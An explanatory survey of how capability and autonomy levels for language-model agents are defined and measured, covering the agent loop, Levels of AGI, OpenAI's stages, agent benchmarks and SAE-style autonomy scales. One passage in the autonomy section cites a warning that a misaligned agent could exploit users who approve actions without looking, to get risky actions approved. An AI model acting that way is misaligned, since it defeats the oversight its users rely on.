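# Capability levels for language-model agents: how they are defined, measured and tied to governance

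## What a language-model agent is and what a level measures

A language-model agent is a language model that, given an instruction, repeatedly chooses an action, calls a software tool and reads the result. Such agents write software, run experiments and repair company databases. Researchers, laboratories and regulators sort them into numbered levels. Some scales rank what an agent can do, usually by comparison with people. Others rank how much a user delegates to it, how much of a job it has taken over, or how soundly its developers have built it. Companies use levels to decide what an agent may do without supervision, and some developers and laws tie safeguards to an agent's level.

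### The agent loop

A language model takes text and produces more text. It works in tokens, short pieces of text that the software represents as whole numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each possible next token is. The software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. A model cannot open a file or run a program on its own, but the text it produces can include a request for other software to do so.

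Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the agent loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. As an example, an agent could be given the small research task of finding which of three learning rates (which set how far each training step moves a network's parameters) gives an image classifier the lowest error on images not used in training.

1. The researcher types the instruction. The software places it in a prompt, along with standing instructions and a description of each tool that the model may request, such as one that runs commands on the computer.
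2. The model writes a plan: read the training script, train three times, compare the errors. Codex includes a tool for recording such a plan and updating it.
3. The model requests a tool call, here a command that prints the training script.
4. The software runs the command and appends the output to the prompt.
5. The model, now working from the longer prompt, requests the first training run. Suppose the run crashes because the computer lacks memory. The error message goes into the prompt too, and the model requests the run again with smaller batches of images. (It then has to use the same batches for all three learning rates, or the comparison is spoilt.)
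6. After the third run the model writes a message to the researcher instead of another tool call, and the loop stops.

The prompt contains the whole history of the task, so it grows with every pass. Its length is limited by the model's context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call. When a Codex conversation exceeds a set length, the software replaces the history with a shorter version. A long task therefore tests both the model and the software that manages the history.

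The agent's closing message is also a poor guide to whether the work was done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. In the learning-rate task, the outcome is three finished runs and their measured errors.

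Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, use the loop to decide whether something is a language-model agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the field and found no standard definition, a problem they trace back to the 1970s. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A system that chooses every step itself but must wait for approval before each one would fit Anthropic's wording but arguably not OpenAI's. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. The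 loop is a narrower test that doesn't require learning, for instance, but anyone can check for it by looking at the software.

### Scaffolds and systems of several agents

The scaffold is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and loop. In the example, it includes everything except the model and the researcher. Anthropic uses "agent harness" and "scaffold" for the same thing, but Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the software that runs the loop and may pause it for a person's approval, and "scaffold" for what adds tools and memory. The confusion is common enough to be the subject of Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

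The scaffold matters when assigning levels because it changes what the same model can do. Without the command tool, the model in the example could only advise the researcher on how to run the comparison. With a limit of four tool calls, it would stop before the third training run. Anthropic therefore describes a test of an agent as a test of the model and harness working together, and a level based on such a test applies to that combination.

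Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one containing several agents that can affect what the others do or know. The agents may be connected by messages, calls from one program to another, or a folder that they all read and write. In the example, a lead agent could assign one learning rate to each of three other agents and compare their results. The three count as separate agents even if they are copies of one design, because each works from its own context. Without a channel to one another or to a lead, they would not form a multi-agent system.

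*From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 108 papers, gives the usual reason for using several agents: single agents such as ReAct, an early design that alternates reasoning with tool use, often struggle when a task requires them to keep track of several things at once in a changing environment. Systems such as MetaGPT divide the work among agents with distinct roles. This division can lead to a kind of failure that no single agent commits. If one helper meets the memory error and shrinks its batches while the other two do not, each has trained its classifier as asked, but the comparison is worthless. Reid and colleagues, who consulted Australian and other firms in mid-2026, found that few organisations yet connect agents by design. The main exception was coding products, in which a lead agent starts workers for parts of a job.

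### A level is a step on an ordinal scale

On an ordinal scale, level 3 is above level 2 and level 2 is above level 1, but the numerals don't show whether the two steps are the same size. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on statistics in human-computer interaction, treats such numerals as labels for that reason. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies a test from classical measurement theory, which classifies a scale by the changes of numbering that leave its structure intact. An ordinal scale can be renumbered in any way that keeps the order, but doing so can change which of two agents has the higher average level.

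- With the steps numbered 1, 2, 3, 4: agent X reaches 1 and 4, a mean of 2.5; agent Y reaches 3 and 3, a mean of 3. Y leads.
- With the same steps numbered 1, 2, 3, 10: X has a mean of 5.5 and Y still has 3. X leads.

Both agents behaved the same way in the two lines. For example, the statement "Y reached the third step on both tasks" is true under either numbering, and the count of how often each agent reached each step doesn't change.

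People still average levels, even though levels are ordinal. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) scores an AI system from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions of self-direction, once while the system works on a user's task and once while it is idle, and averages each set of scores into a composite. It keeps the two composites separate and presents the full profile of scores as the meaningful result, which is better to read than the composites. Researchers in several disciplines have argued about averaging ordinal data for nearly a century, and *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* calls the dispute inconclusive.

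One solution is to define the levels so that the spacing between them has meaning. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates how demanding a test question is, from 0 to 5 and above, and claims a ratio scale, which has a true zero and on which twice the number means twice the quantity. On its scale for how hard an answer is to guess, a question that one guesser in 10 would get right is at level 1, and a question that one in 1,000 would get right is at level 3. Averaging makes sense on this scale because each level makes a lucky guess ten times less likely. The case is weaker for the paper's knowledge scales, whose levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Whether those stages are equally far apart is a judgement, and few scales for agents justify their spacing even that well.

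### Four quantities that share one word

"Level" can refer to at least four properties of an agent or of the work it does. One can change without the others because each depends on different things.

| Quantity | What a higher step means | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent can do harder tasks, or do the same tasks better | A better model or scaffold |
| Autonomy | The agent decides and does more without a person | Permissions and approval steps |
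| Automation | AI does more of a given piece of work, and people do less | How an organisation divides the work |
| Engineering maturity | The release has better safeguards, with stronger proof that they work | Engineering and testing of the release |

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil describe a system of agents that maintains a platform for drilling-sensor data and is rated higher on capability than on autonomy. When asked to find and fix data gaps, a supervisor agent has one specialist agent locate the gap, another search the logs for the cause, and a third start a repair job. They rate the system C4 on a capability scale from C1 to C5 because it can plan and complete an open-ended piece of work from a goal. The company runs it at only A3 on a matching scale of allowed autonomy, with a person who watches the results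 and approves consequential actions. An unchecked repair job could corrupt data that other systems use. They add that the company could equally run the system at A2 without changing its capability, in which case it would only recommend repairs and people would carry them out.

The authors rated their own company's system, and they leave the question of how much such ratings vary to future work. But the distinction between capability and autonomy does not depend on whether C4 is the right grade. In their framework, capability sets only the maximum level of autonomy. A C4 system may run at A4 or at any level below it.

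An agent's capability also doesn't by itself determine how much work it automates. An agent might handle every literature search in a laboratory without help, but if searches take up a twentieth of the researchers' hours, people still do nearly all of the laboratory's work. An agent can also do well on tests and be badly built. The learning-rate agent might pick the right answer every time, but if its scaffold sets no limit on steps or spending, a single tool that always fails could keep it running all night.

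*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) tries to grade that last weakness. Its scale gives a single release of an agent between 0 and 7 "stripes", based on 40 properties such as whether runs have a limit and whether consequential actions wait for approval. The scale excludes the capability of the underlying model. Most of the authors work at a company, Algen.AI, and they say that nobody has yet validated the levels.

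### Four questions to ask of any scale

A reader who meets a new scale can get most of the way to understanding it by asking:

1. What unit does it describe?
2. What quantity does it order?
3. Where do the cut-offs lie?
4. What evidence places a system on a step?

A level may apply to a model, a model with its scaffold, a system of several agents, or the organisation that uses them. In the ExxonMobil case, each specialist agent rates C3 on its own and the whole system rates C4, so "the agent's level" could mean either. Naik and colleagues sorted existing maturity and readiness models by the unit they grade and found that many grade a company or its development process, while only two grade an individual agent. They themselves rate one fixed version of the code, and the result lapses with the next release.

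Zheng and colleagues object that scales modelled on the levels of driving automation often combine what a system can do and what it is allowed to do into a single progression. Even scales that each measure only one quantity can still cause confusion when they use the same numbers. Level 4 on one scale may describe performance relative to human experts, while level 4 on another describes how little the user has to do, and there is no way to convert between the two.

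Cut-offs can affect a level more than any other part of the scale. AgentStripes computes a weighted score out of 100 by averaging ordinal ratings, but it also sets minimum requirements that apply whatever the score. Naik and colleagues tried it on 30 public repositories. Varying the weights and other settings together changed the final level of at most one repository, but lowering the minimum rating for safety properties, which they had set by their own judgement, from "adequate" to "basic" changed the level of 13.

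A cut-off also needs a rule for counting repeated attempts, since agents do not perform the same way every time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on three attempts out of four. It has about a 42 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. For most pass marks, whether the agent passes depends on which of these probabilities the scale uses.

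AgentStripes grades the evidence for a rating separately from the rating itself. Evidence can range from the developer's description to tests by an independent party, and levels above two stripes require proof from actual runs. Naik and colleagues ran none of the 30 agents, so none could be rated above two stripes, however well it was built. They could not settle the level of 12 agents because the language models that served as judges had not seen the relevant files. Repeating the judgement on the same evidence gave the same level in 27 of 30 cases. In a separate comparison of 22 repositories, where fresh judges mostly saw a different selection of files, only 11 kept their level.

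## Levels defined by what an agent can do

The two best-known capability scales came from attempts to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most human mental work. Researchers at Google DeepMind posted theirs in November 2023, and OpenAI showed its own to employees in July 2024. Two scales from 2026 are based instead on how agents behave on test tasks, and they define levels by the demands that separate weak agents from strong ones.

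### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, the conference version of the DeepMind proposal, examined nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them:

1. A definition should concern what a system can do, whatever the mechanism. A system therefore needs neither consciousness nor human-like thinking to qualify.
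2. It should cover both generality and performance. A model that attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong has breadth without enough depth.
3. It should cover cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are optional.
4. It should depend on what a system has shown it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Otherwise legal or social obstacles could keep a system off a level it had earned.
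5. Test tasks should resemble things that people value, even if these are harder to score automatically.
6. It should mark stages along the way as well as the destination.

The sixth principle lets Morris and colleagues place competing definitions of AGI on one scale. Two researchers argued in 2023 that models like the one behind ChatGPT were already AGI because they could handle so many kinds of task. OpenAI's charter reserved the term for systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues put the first definition at level 1 and the second at level 4.

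The scale is a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems, as placed in 2023 | General systems, as placed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
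| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess and Go programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

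Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the first version, and older articles still use that name. The placements are too old to be a guide to current agents. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that the placements were approximate even at the time, because no standard set of tasks existed to check them against. They rated the chatbots of 2023 Emerging overall because they thought the chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

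The comparison group depends on the level. Level 1 compares the agent with unskilled people, levels 2 to 4 with adults who have the skill in question, and level 5 with everyone. For English writing, the skilled group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. For other skills, the group is harder to define. An agent's statistical work might be at the 70th percentile among people who have passed an introductory course but at the 10th among working statisticians, which would make it Competent compared with the first group and Emerging compared with the second. Whichever group is used, someone has to test its members on the same tasks as the agent.

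A level on this scale also describes what a system can do at its best. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but they thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users couldn't write prompts that brought out its best work. The paper rates autonomy on a separate scale.

The cut-offs for generality are much looser than those for performance. A general system must reach a given level on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count, what share a system must pass or whether any are compulsory. They propose no benchmark, but they say testers should keep adding new tasks to any such benchmark, since nobody can list everything a general system might do.

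### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's scale became public through press reports. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* described five levels that the company had shown staff at a meeting that week. Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document defining them, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) repeats the definitions. The two descriptions differ in places.

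| Level | Definition in OpenAI's document, from Axios | Description in Bloomberg's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | Can interact with people in conversational language |
| 2, Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3, Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Can spend several days acting for a user |
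| 4, Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5, Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | Can do the work of an organisation |

The document's wording might put any model that can call a tool at level 3, including the learning-rate agent that crashed on its first run. Bloomberg's description would require that agent to work for days. Level 4 is similarly ambiguous, because an agent that searches the literature for an inventor aids in invention without inventing anything.

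OpenAI's executives told staff in July 2024 that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. Nobody outside the company could check this, because the published definitions don't specify any tasks, a pass mark or who judges the results. Axios suggested that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI considered the levels a work in progress and planned to collect feedback.

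Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, also pointed out that none of the five levels is labelled AGI and that the scale does not mention superintelligence. The omission of AGI mattered commercially at the time because OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point. Without AGI on the scale, people outside the board could not use it to predict the decision.

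The stages also measure different things. Level 2 compares a system with an educated person, level 3 concerns whether it can act for a user and, in Bloomberg's version, for how long, and level 5 compares it with a whole organisation. A system can therefore reach them out of order. A weak model with a good scaffold can take actions for a user (level 3) without being able to solve problems like someone with a doctorate (level 2), and OpenAI's definitions include no rule for placing it.

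### Scales built from agents' behaviour

In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) arrived at their levels by reading through agents' failures. They work at Surge AI, which built CoreCraft, a simulated online shop for computer parts. The agent plays a customer-support worker, with tools for searching and changing records of customers, orders, products and support tickets. People with experience in customer support wrote the 150 tasks. An easy task is to count the refunds the shop made in July 2025. A harder one is to work out why the parts in a customer's order are incompatible and suggest the cheapest fix. Another language model judged each result against a human-written rubric.

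The team tested twelve models in November and December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, completing 61 per cent of the tasks, against 57 per cent for GPT-5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed 40 per cent and Amazon's Nova 2 Pro 27 per cent, up from 19 and 4 per cent for their predecessors. (The paper puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 second and Gemini 3 Pro third, although its own figure for GPT-5 is well above Gemini's.) The failures fell into five groups, which Ritchie and colleagues arranged as levels:

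1. Tool use. Asked about customers in the gold and platinum loyalty tiers, Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer's ID number.
2. Planning. Asked who had bought a recalled product, two models put the product's name in the field for its ID. They needed to look up the ID first.
3. Adaptability. A search for the brand "Vortex Labs" found nothing because the database spelled it "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded that the shop did not stock the cards, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried other searches.
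4. Groundedness, which means keeping to the facts of the situation. The prompt gave the date as September 2025, but Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024 and then presented them as orders from 2025.
5. Common-sense reasoning. A customer wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived. GPT-5 found the message but did not mark it as a return.

Weaker models failed mostly at levels 1 and 2, and the strongest mostly at levels 4 and 5. Ritchie and colleagues warn that development "is not strictly linear" because the capabilities overlap and can improve together, and even the best models sometimes misuse a basic tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once searched with an email address it had made up, a level 4 failure, and then recovered by trying other details, a level 3 success. Ritchie and colleagues recommend using the hierarchy to diagnose where a model goes wrong. It can't be used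 to place a model on a level because it has no pass marks.

There is also little evidence for the order so far. The paper gives examples of each failure but leaves counting failures per level for any model to future work. The order may partly reflect the sequence of steps in a task. An agent that can't make the first search never gets to the customer's message, so its failures will look like tool-use failures whether or not it would have understood the message. Ritchie and colleagues similarly observe that the weaker models rarely got far enough for common sense to be the obstacle. Testing whether those models had common sense would require giving them the search results and asking only for the judgement.

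*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) builds its levels into the tasks in advance. Its 30 tasks are split evenly across six tiers, and each tier adds one demand. All the tasks use the same eight simple tools and a small fixed database, so a changed website can't cause a failure. An agent passes if it answers correctly, uses the tools in the required way and does nothing forbidden, such as inventing a tool. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with between 0.27 and 32 billion parameters. The table compares GPT-5 with gemma4:26b, the open-weight model with the best overall score.

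| Tier | Added demand | gemma4:26b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Follow instructions without tools | 100% | 80% |
| A | Make one tool call | 100% | 98% |
| B | Make two calls, the second using the result of the first | 73% | 82% |
| C | Choose the next step according to a result | 53% | 51% |
| D | Combine several sources and resolve conflicts between them | 40% | 42% |
| E | Plan over many steps while keeping to lasting constraints | 0% | 10% |
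| All | | 60% | 60% |

Overall, gemma4:26b and GPT-5 were equivalent within a margin of 10 percentage points that Karmakar and Chatterjee had set beforehand. When run on a desktop computer, gemma4:26b cost about a fifteenth as much per completed task as GPT-5. GPT-5 was clearly better in tier E, though neither model was reliable there. Tiers B, C and D had too few paired runs to establish whether the models were equivalent. Karmakar and Chatterjee conclude that companies can give routine steps to small models and keep large ones for long plans.

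The tiers are in order of difficulty for most models, but not for all. One model with 2 billion parameters, qwen3.5:2b, passed 44 per cent of its runs in tier A0, 68 per cent in A and 80 per cent in B, although the tasks are meant to get harder. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 20 per cent in tier C and 36 per cent in D. These gaps are larger than the reported margins of error, but those margins cover only reruns and rewordings of the same tasks. Each tier has only five tasks, so one unusual task can change a score substantially. All of GPT-5's failures in tier A0 came from one summary task, in which it used technical terms that the automatic checker did not recognise. Karmakar and Chatterjee deny that their test setup is to blame, since smaller models passed the task, but the checker may still have marked down a good summary because it lacked particular words.

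A tier result can reflect the scaffold as well as the model. The open-weight model ministral-3:8b failed a tier E purchasing task in all five attempts. Karmakar and Chatterjee then added a line to the prompt telling it to call the tool for submitting its decision, and it passed five times out of five. It had been working out the answer without submitting it. The same line did not improve the results of four other models. There is also no human baseline, so nobody knows how many people would pass tier E.

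### Can one level describe an uneven agent?

With a pass mark of 80 per cent, the highest tier that qwen3.5:2b passes is B. But it fails A0, so it has no tier if an agent must also pass every lower tier.

The Levels of AGI scale runs into the same difficulty. Suppose an agent takes five tests and each result is a percentile of skilled adults:

| Task | Percentile | Level on that task |
|---|---|---|
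| Fix faults in software | 99 | Exceptional |
| Summarise research papers | 94 | Expert |
| Analyse experimental data | 91 | Expert |
| Answer customers' questions | 62 | Competent |
| Learn an unfamiliar tool from its manual | 20 | Emerging |

There are several ways to turn these five results into one level:

- The minimum is 20, so the agent is Emerging.
- The median, the middle result, is 91, so it is Expert.
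- If "most tasks" means four out of five, the agent reaches at least the 62nd percentile on most tasks, so it is Competent.

The third rule depends on what "most" means. If three out of five tasks is enough, the rule always gives the same answer as the median, because the third-best of five results is the median. If the agent must pass 90 per cent of the tasks, it has to pass all five, so the rule gives the same answer as the minimum.

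Morris and colleagues' paper supports more than one of these readings. It describes the rating as the minimum performance over most tasks, and says that a system can be assumed to have a level if it passes the majority of a future benchmark at that level. But it also says that the required share will probably be very high, though below 100 per cent, and that a critic can show a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. This last test is close to the minimum rule. If learning new skills is compulsory, which the paper leaves open, the agent in the example is Emerging even if four out of five is otherwise enough.

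An agent's level depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the rule. If the testers replace the manual-reading task with a second customer-service task on which the agent also reaches the 62nd percentile, its minimum rises from 20 to 62 and the same agent moves from Emerging to Competent.

Agents at the same level can also differ in ways that matter to a user. A second agent that reaches the 55th percentile on all five original tasks would be Competent under the four-out-of-five rule, as the first agent is. A software company would want the first, which is far better at fixing faults, while an office that changes its tools every month might do better with the second.

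Morris and colleagues anticipated some of this and suggest that a model's documentation should list its mixture of levels alongside the overall rating. They defend having an overall rating by arguing that people are uneven too, yet we still call them generally intelligent. They also expect that a broad enough system's remaining failures will eventually be too specialised to matter. The comparison with people has limits, however. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the trouble with generative AI is that its errors are local and hard to foresee, so a small change in wording or formatting can turn a success into a failure. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. People who delegate work to such a system need to know where it fails, and they can't learn this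 from an average or an overall level.

Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, who co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, later helped write *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The later paper replaces the overall rating with a more detailed "cognitive profile" of ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to people and to the AI system, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. By this account, a system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, however strong it is on the others, and would probably struggle with some real-world work.

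The profile and the earlier scale use different comparison groups, so a result on the profile can't be converted directly to a level on the scale. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues used people who had the skill. Most adults have never analysed experimental data for a living, so an agent could outperform 90 per cent of the adult sample at it and still be worse than the median analyst.

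Scoring each faculty brings back part of the original problem. A memory score, for example, has to combine several memory tests, so somebody must choose the tests and a rule for combining them. Burnell and colleagues suggest statistical models that could do this better than a simple sum, and they want every score to come with its uncertainty. So far they have profiled only three hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a blog post that introduced the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outside researchers to a hackathon to build the evaluations. Nobody yet knows how well the faculties predict performance at work, so Burnell and colleagues advise companies to test a system on the actual job before using it.

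*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult and keeps a single total out of 100, with up to 10 points for each of ten domains. GPT-5 scored 57, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep hold of new information. Because the domain scores are added together, a system could score 90 with no such memory. A score of 100 requires full marks in every domain, but every system scored in the paper is far below that. The paper also publishes the ten domain scores, and GPT-5's zero for memory storage is probably more useful than its total to someone planning a long project.

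A system's highest score can matter more than its lowest or typical score in judging how dangerous it is. Morris and colleagues warn that a system may be dangerous if it acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Under the minimum rule, which sets a system's level by its lowest score, that system would be rated Emerging for its weak ethical reasoning even if it were better at chemistry than 99 per cent of chemists.

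## Levels defined by how much is left to the agent

Autonomy scales rank how much an agent may decide and do without a person. An agent that does expert work can still rank low if the company using it makes it ask before every step. The idea is decades older than language models, and several scales for agents copy their levels from those for self-driving cars.

### From undersea robots to cars

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is a study of underwater robots that people operate from a distance. An operator could steer a robot's arm by hand, or record a routine for taking a nut off a bolt and let the computer run it. The study describes ten levels of automation, from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer does the whole task without help or direction. Sheridan and Verplank meant the levels to show designers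 their options, and they thought complete automation unlikely.

The best-known scale today is SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard for road vehicles that engineers call J3016. It has six levels:

- Level 0: the driver does all the driving.
- Level 1: one automated function assists the driver.
- Level 2: several functions work together, such as steering and speed control in a traffic jam, but the driver must watch the road.
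- Level 3: the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over.
- Level 4: the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and no driver needs to step in.
- Level 5: the system does all the driving under all conditions.

The largest change comes between levels 2 and 3. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the entire driving task while it is switched on, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. Between levels 4 and 5, the person's role stays the same and only the range of conditions in which the system can drive grows. The scale therefore ranks systems by both the person's role and the range of conditions.

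*Automated Driving*, SAE's summary of an earlier edition, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative". Being at level 4 does not make a car better than one at level 2, and manufacturers need not introduce the levels in order.

### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. To show how the levels differ, they describe how an agent would handle the same request at each one, using the same model, tools and computer. The user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and use the same desktop as the user.

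1. Operator. The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code while the user charts the data. It does nothing until the user asks for it or approves it, so the user has full control throughout.
2. Collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. They divide the work, with the agent reading and summarising reports while the user analyses the data. If the agent gets stuck in an endless search or invents references, the user can take over its part at any time.
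3. Consultant. The agent plans the research and carries it out, but it asks the user to comment on the plan, check its references and say which literature deserves a closer look. The user can pause it and have a step redone. There may be no way to take over the work or edit the agent's output.
4. Approver. The agent displays its plan for information only, then chooses the datasets and analyses them. It stops when it needs a password, cannot get past an obstacle or reaches an action that requires approval. The user can list such actions beforehand, and says yes or no when the agent asks.
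5. Observer. The agent plans and writes the whole report, and finds its own way around obstacles. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch, but can't change what it does.

Levels 3 and 4 can look alike, since at both the agent does the work and sometimes stops to ask the user something, but they differ in what it asks. A level 3 agent might ask how the user wants a report formatted. In Feng and colleagues' example, a level 4 agent proposes a short document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm. If the user refuses, it offers other formats to choose from.

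They don't treat a higher level as an improvement. Level 1 suits work in which mistakes have serious consequences and someone must answer for them. Level 2 suits people who want to learn a skill by practising it, and level 4 suits tasks with many small decisions that do little harm if they go wrong. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that it could be justified in a sealed test environment, or where the material is so complex that a person's corrections would make the result worse.

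The user's control at these levels may be weaker in practice than in the definitions. Feng and colleagues warn that people who approve many actions can lose interest and start approving without looking, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this to get risky actions approved. Lassiter and Bent cite an experiment by Shome and colleagues (2026) in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Others hesitated to give it instructions because they couldn't tell how much it would do in response.

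The five roles also combine how often the agent asks the user with what the user can do without being asked, although a developer can set the two separately. Suppose a coding agent never asks its user anything, but the user can interrupt it at any moment and change its plan. A single scale has no level for this agent, because it asks as little as a level 5 agent but gives its user at least as much control as a level 3 agent does. Morris and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's general point that a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control.

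### Three other scales

Morris and colleagues, whose capability levels compare AI with skilled adults, also proposed six levels of autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels to agents in general, describing each level by how far the system depends on its principal, the person or people who direct it. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the SAE levels to agents that manage, clean and analyse data.

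| Level | Morris and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI: a person does everything | Acts only as the principal dictates | No agent: people do all the data work |
| 1 | Tool: a person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts | Does a single task; the principal directly oversees all others | Answers questions and suggests code, which people run and check |
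| 2 | Consultant: AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take control | Uses tools to carry out procedures in a workflow that people designed |
| 3 | Collaborator: a person and AI work as equals | Does most tasks; needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Designs and runs the whole workflow under supervision |
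| 4 | Expert: AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does sub-tasks | Does all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them | Looks for problems and deals with them without instructions or supervision |
| 5 | Agent: fully autonomous AI | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Invents new methods; people are unnecessary |

Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that gives advice when a person asks, while Feng and colleagues use it for a user who gives advice when the agent asks. The term therefore comes before "collaborator" on the first scale and after it on the second.

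The scales also disagree about the top level. Morris and colleagues assume that a level 5 agent can act as intended without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. Feng and colleagues would not place an agent that consults people at level 5, because the user at that level is an observer who has no means of answering.

An agent's level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale depends on what counts as a task. An agent that only sorts incoming invoices, without oversight, could be rated level 1 because it does a single task, or level 5 because it does all of its tasks unsupervised. The SAE scale avoids most of this difficulty because it covers one task, driving, and defines it in detail.

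Database tuning, one of the jobs Luo and colleagues discuss, shows how their lower levels differ. At level 0 an administrator adjusts the settings by trial and error. A level 1 agent recommends settings, and the administrator must test them. A level 2 agent can try out settings on the database and observe the results, but it follows a procedure people wrote. At level 3 the agent would design the procedure itself. Luo and colleagues place most existing research systems at levels 1 and 2. They call a few "Proto-L3" because these can organise a long piece of work, typically with a selected set of tools in a restricted environment.

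Their scale deliberately links autonomy to capability and responsibility, which makes it hard to place agents that have much more of one than another. An agent that invents a new algorithm but needs approval for every step fits level 5 in capability but falls far below it in autonomy. An agent that does any job it is given without supervision, but never looks for jobs, falls between levels 3 and 4. Zheng and colleagues criticize scales modelled on driving for combining what a system can do with what it is allowed to do, and that criticism applies well to this scale.

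### Does capability set the level of autonomy?

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and from the environment in which it works. Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability "unlocks" levels of autonomy, meaning that it makes them possible or likely to succeed, but does not require anyone to use them. They expect AI to work as a consultant at their Emerging level of general capability, a collaborator at Competent, an expert at Expert and a fully autonomous agent at Exceptional or above.

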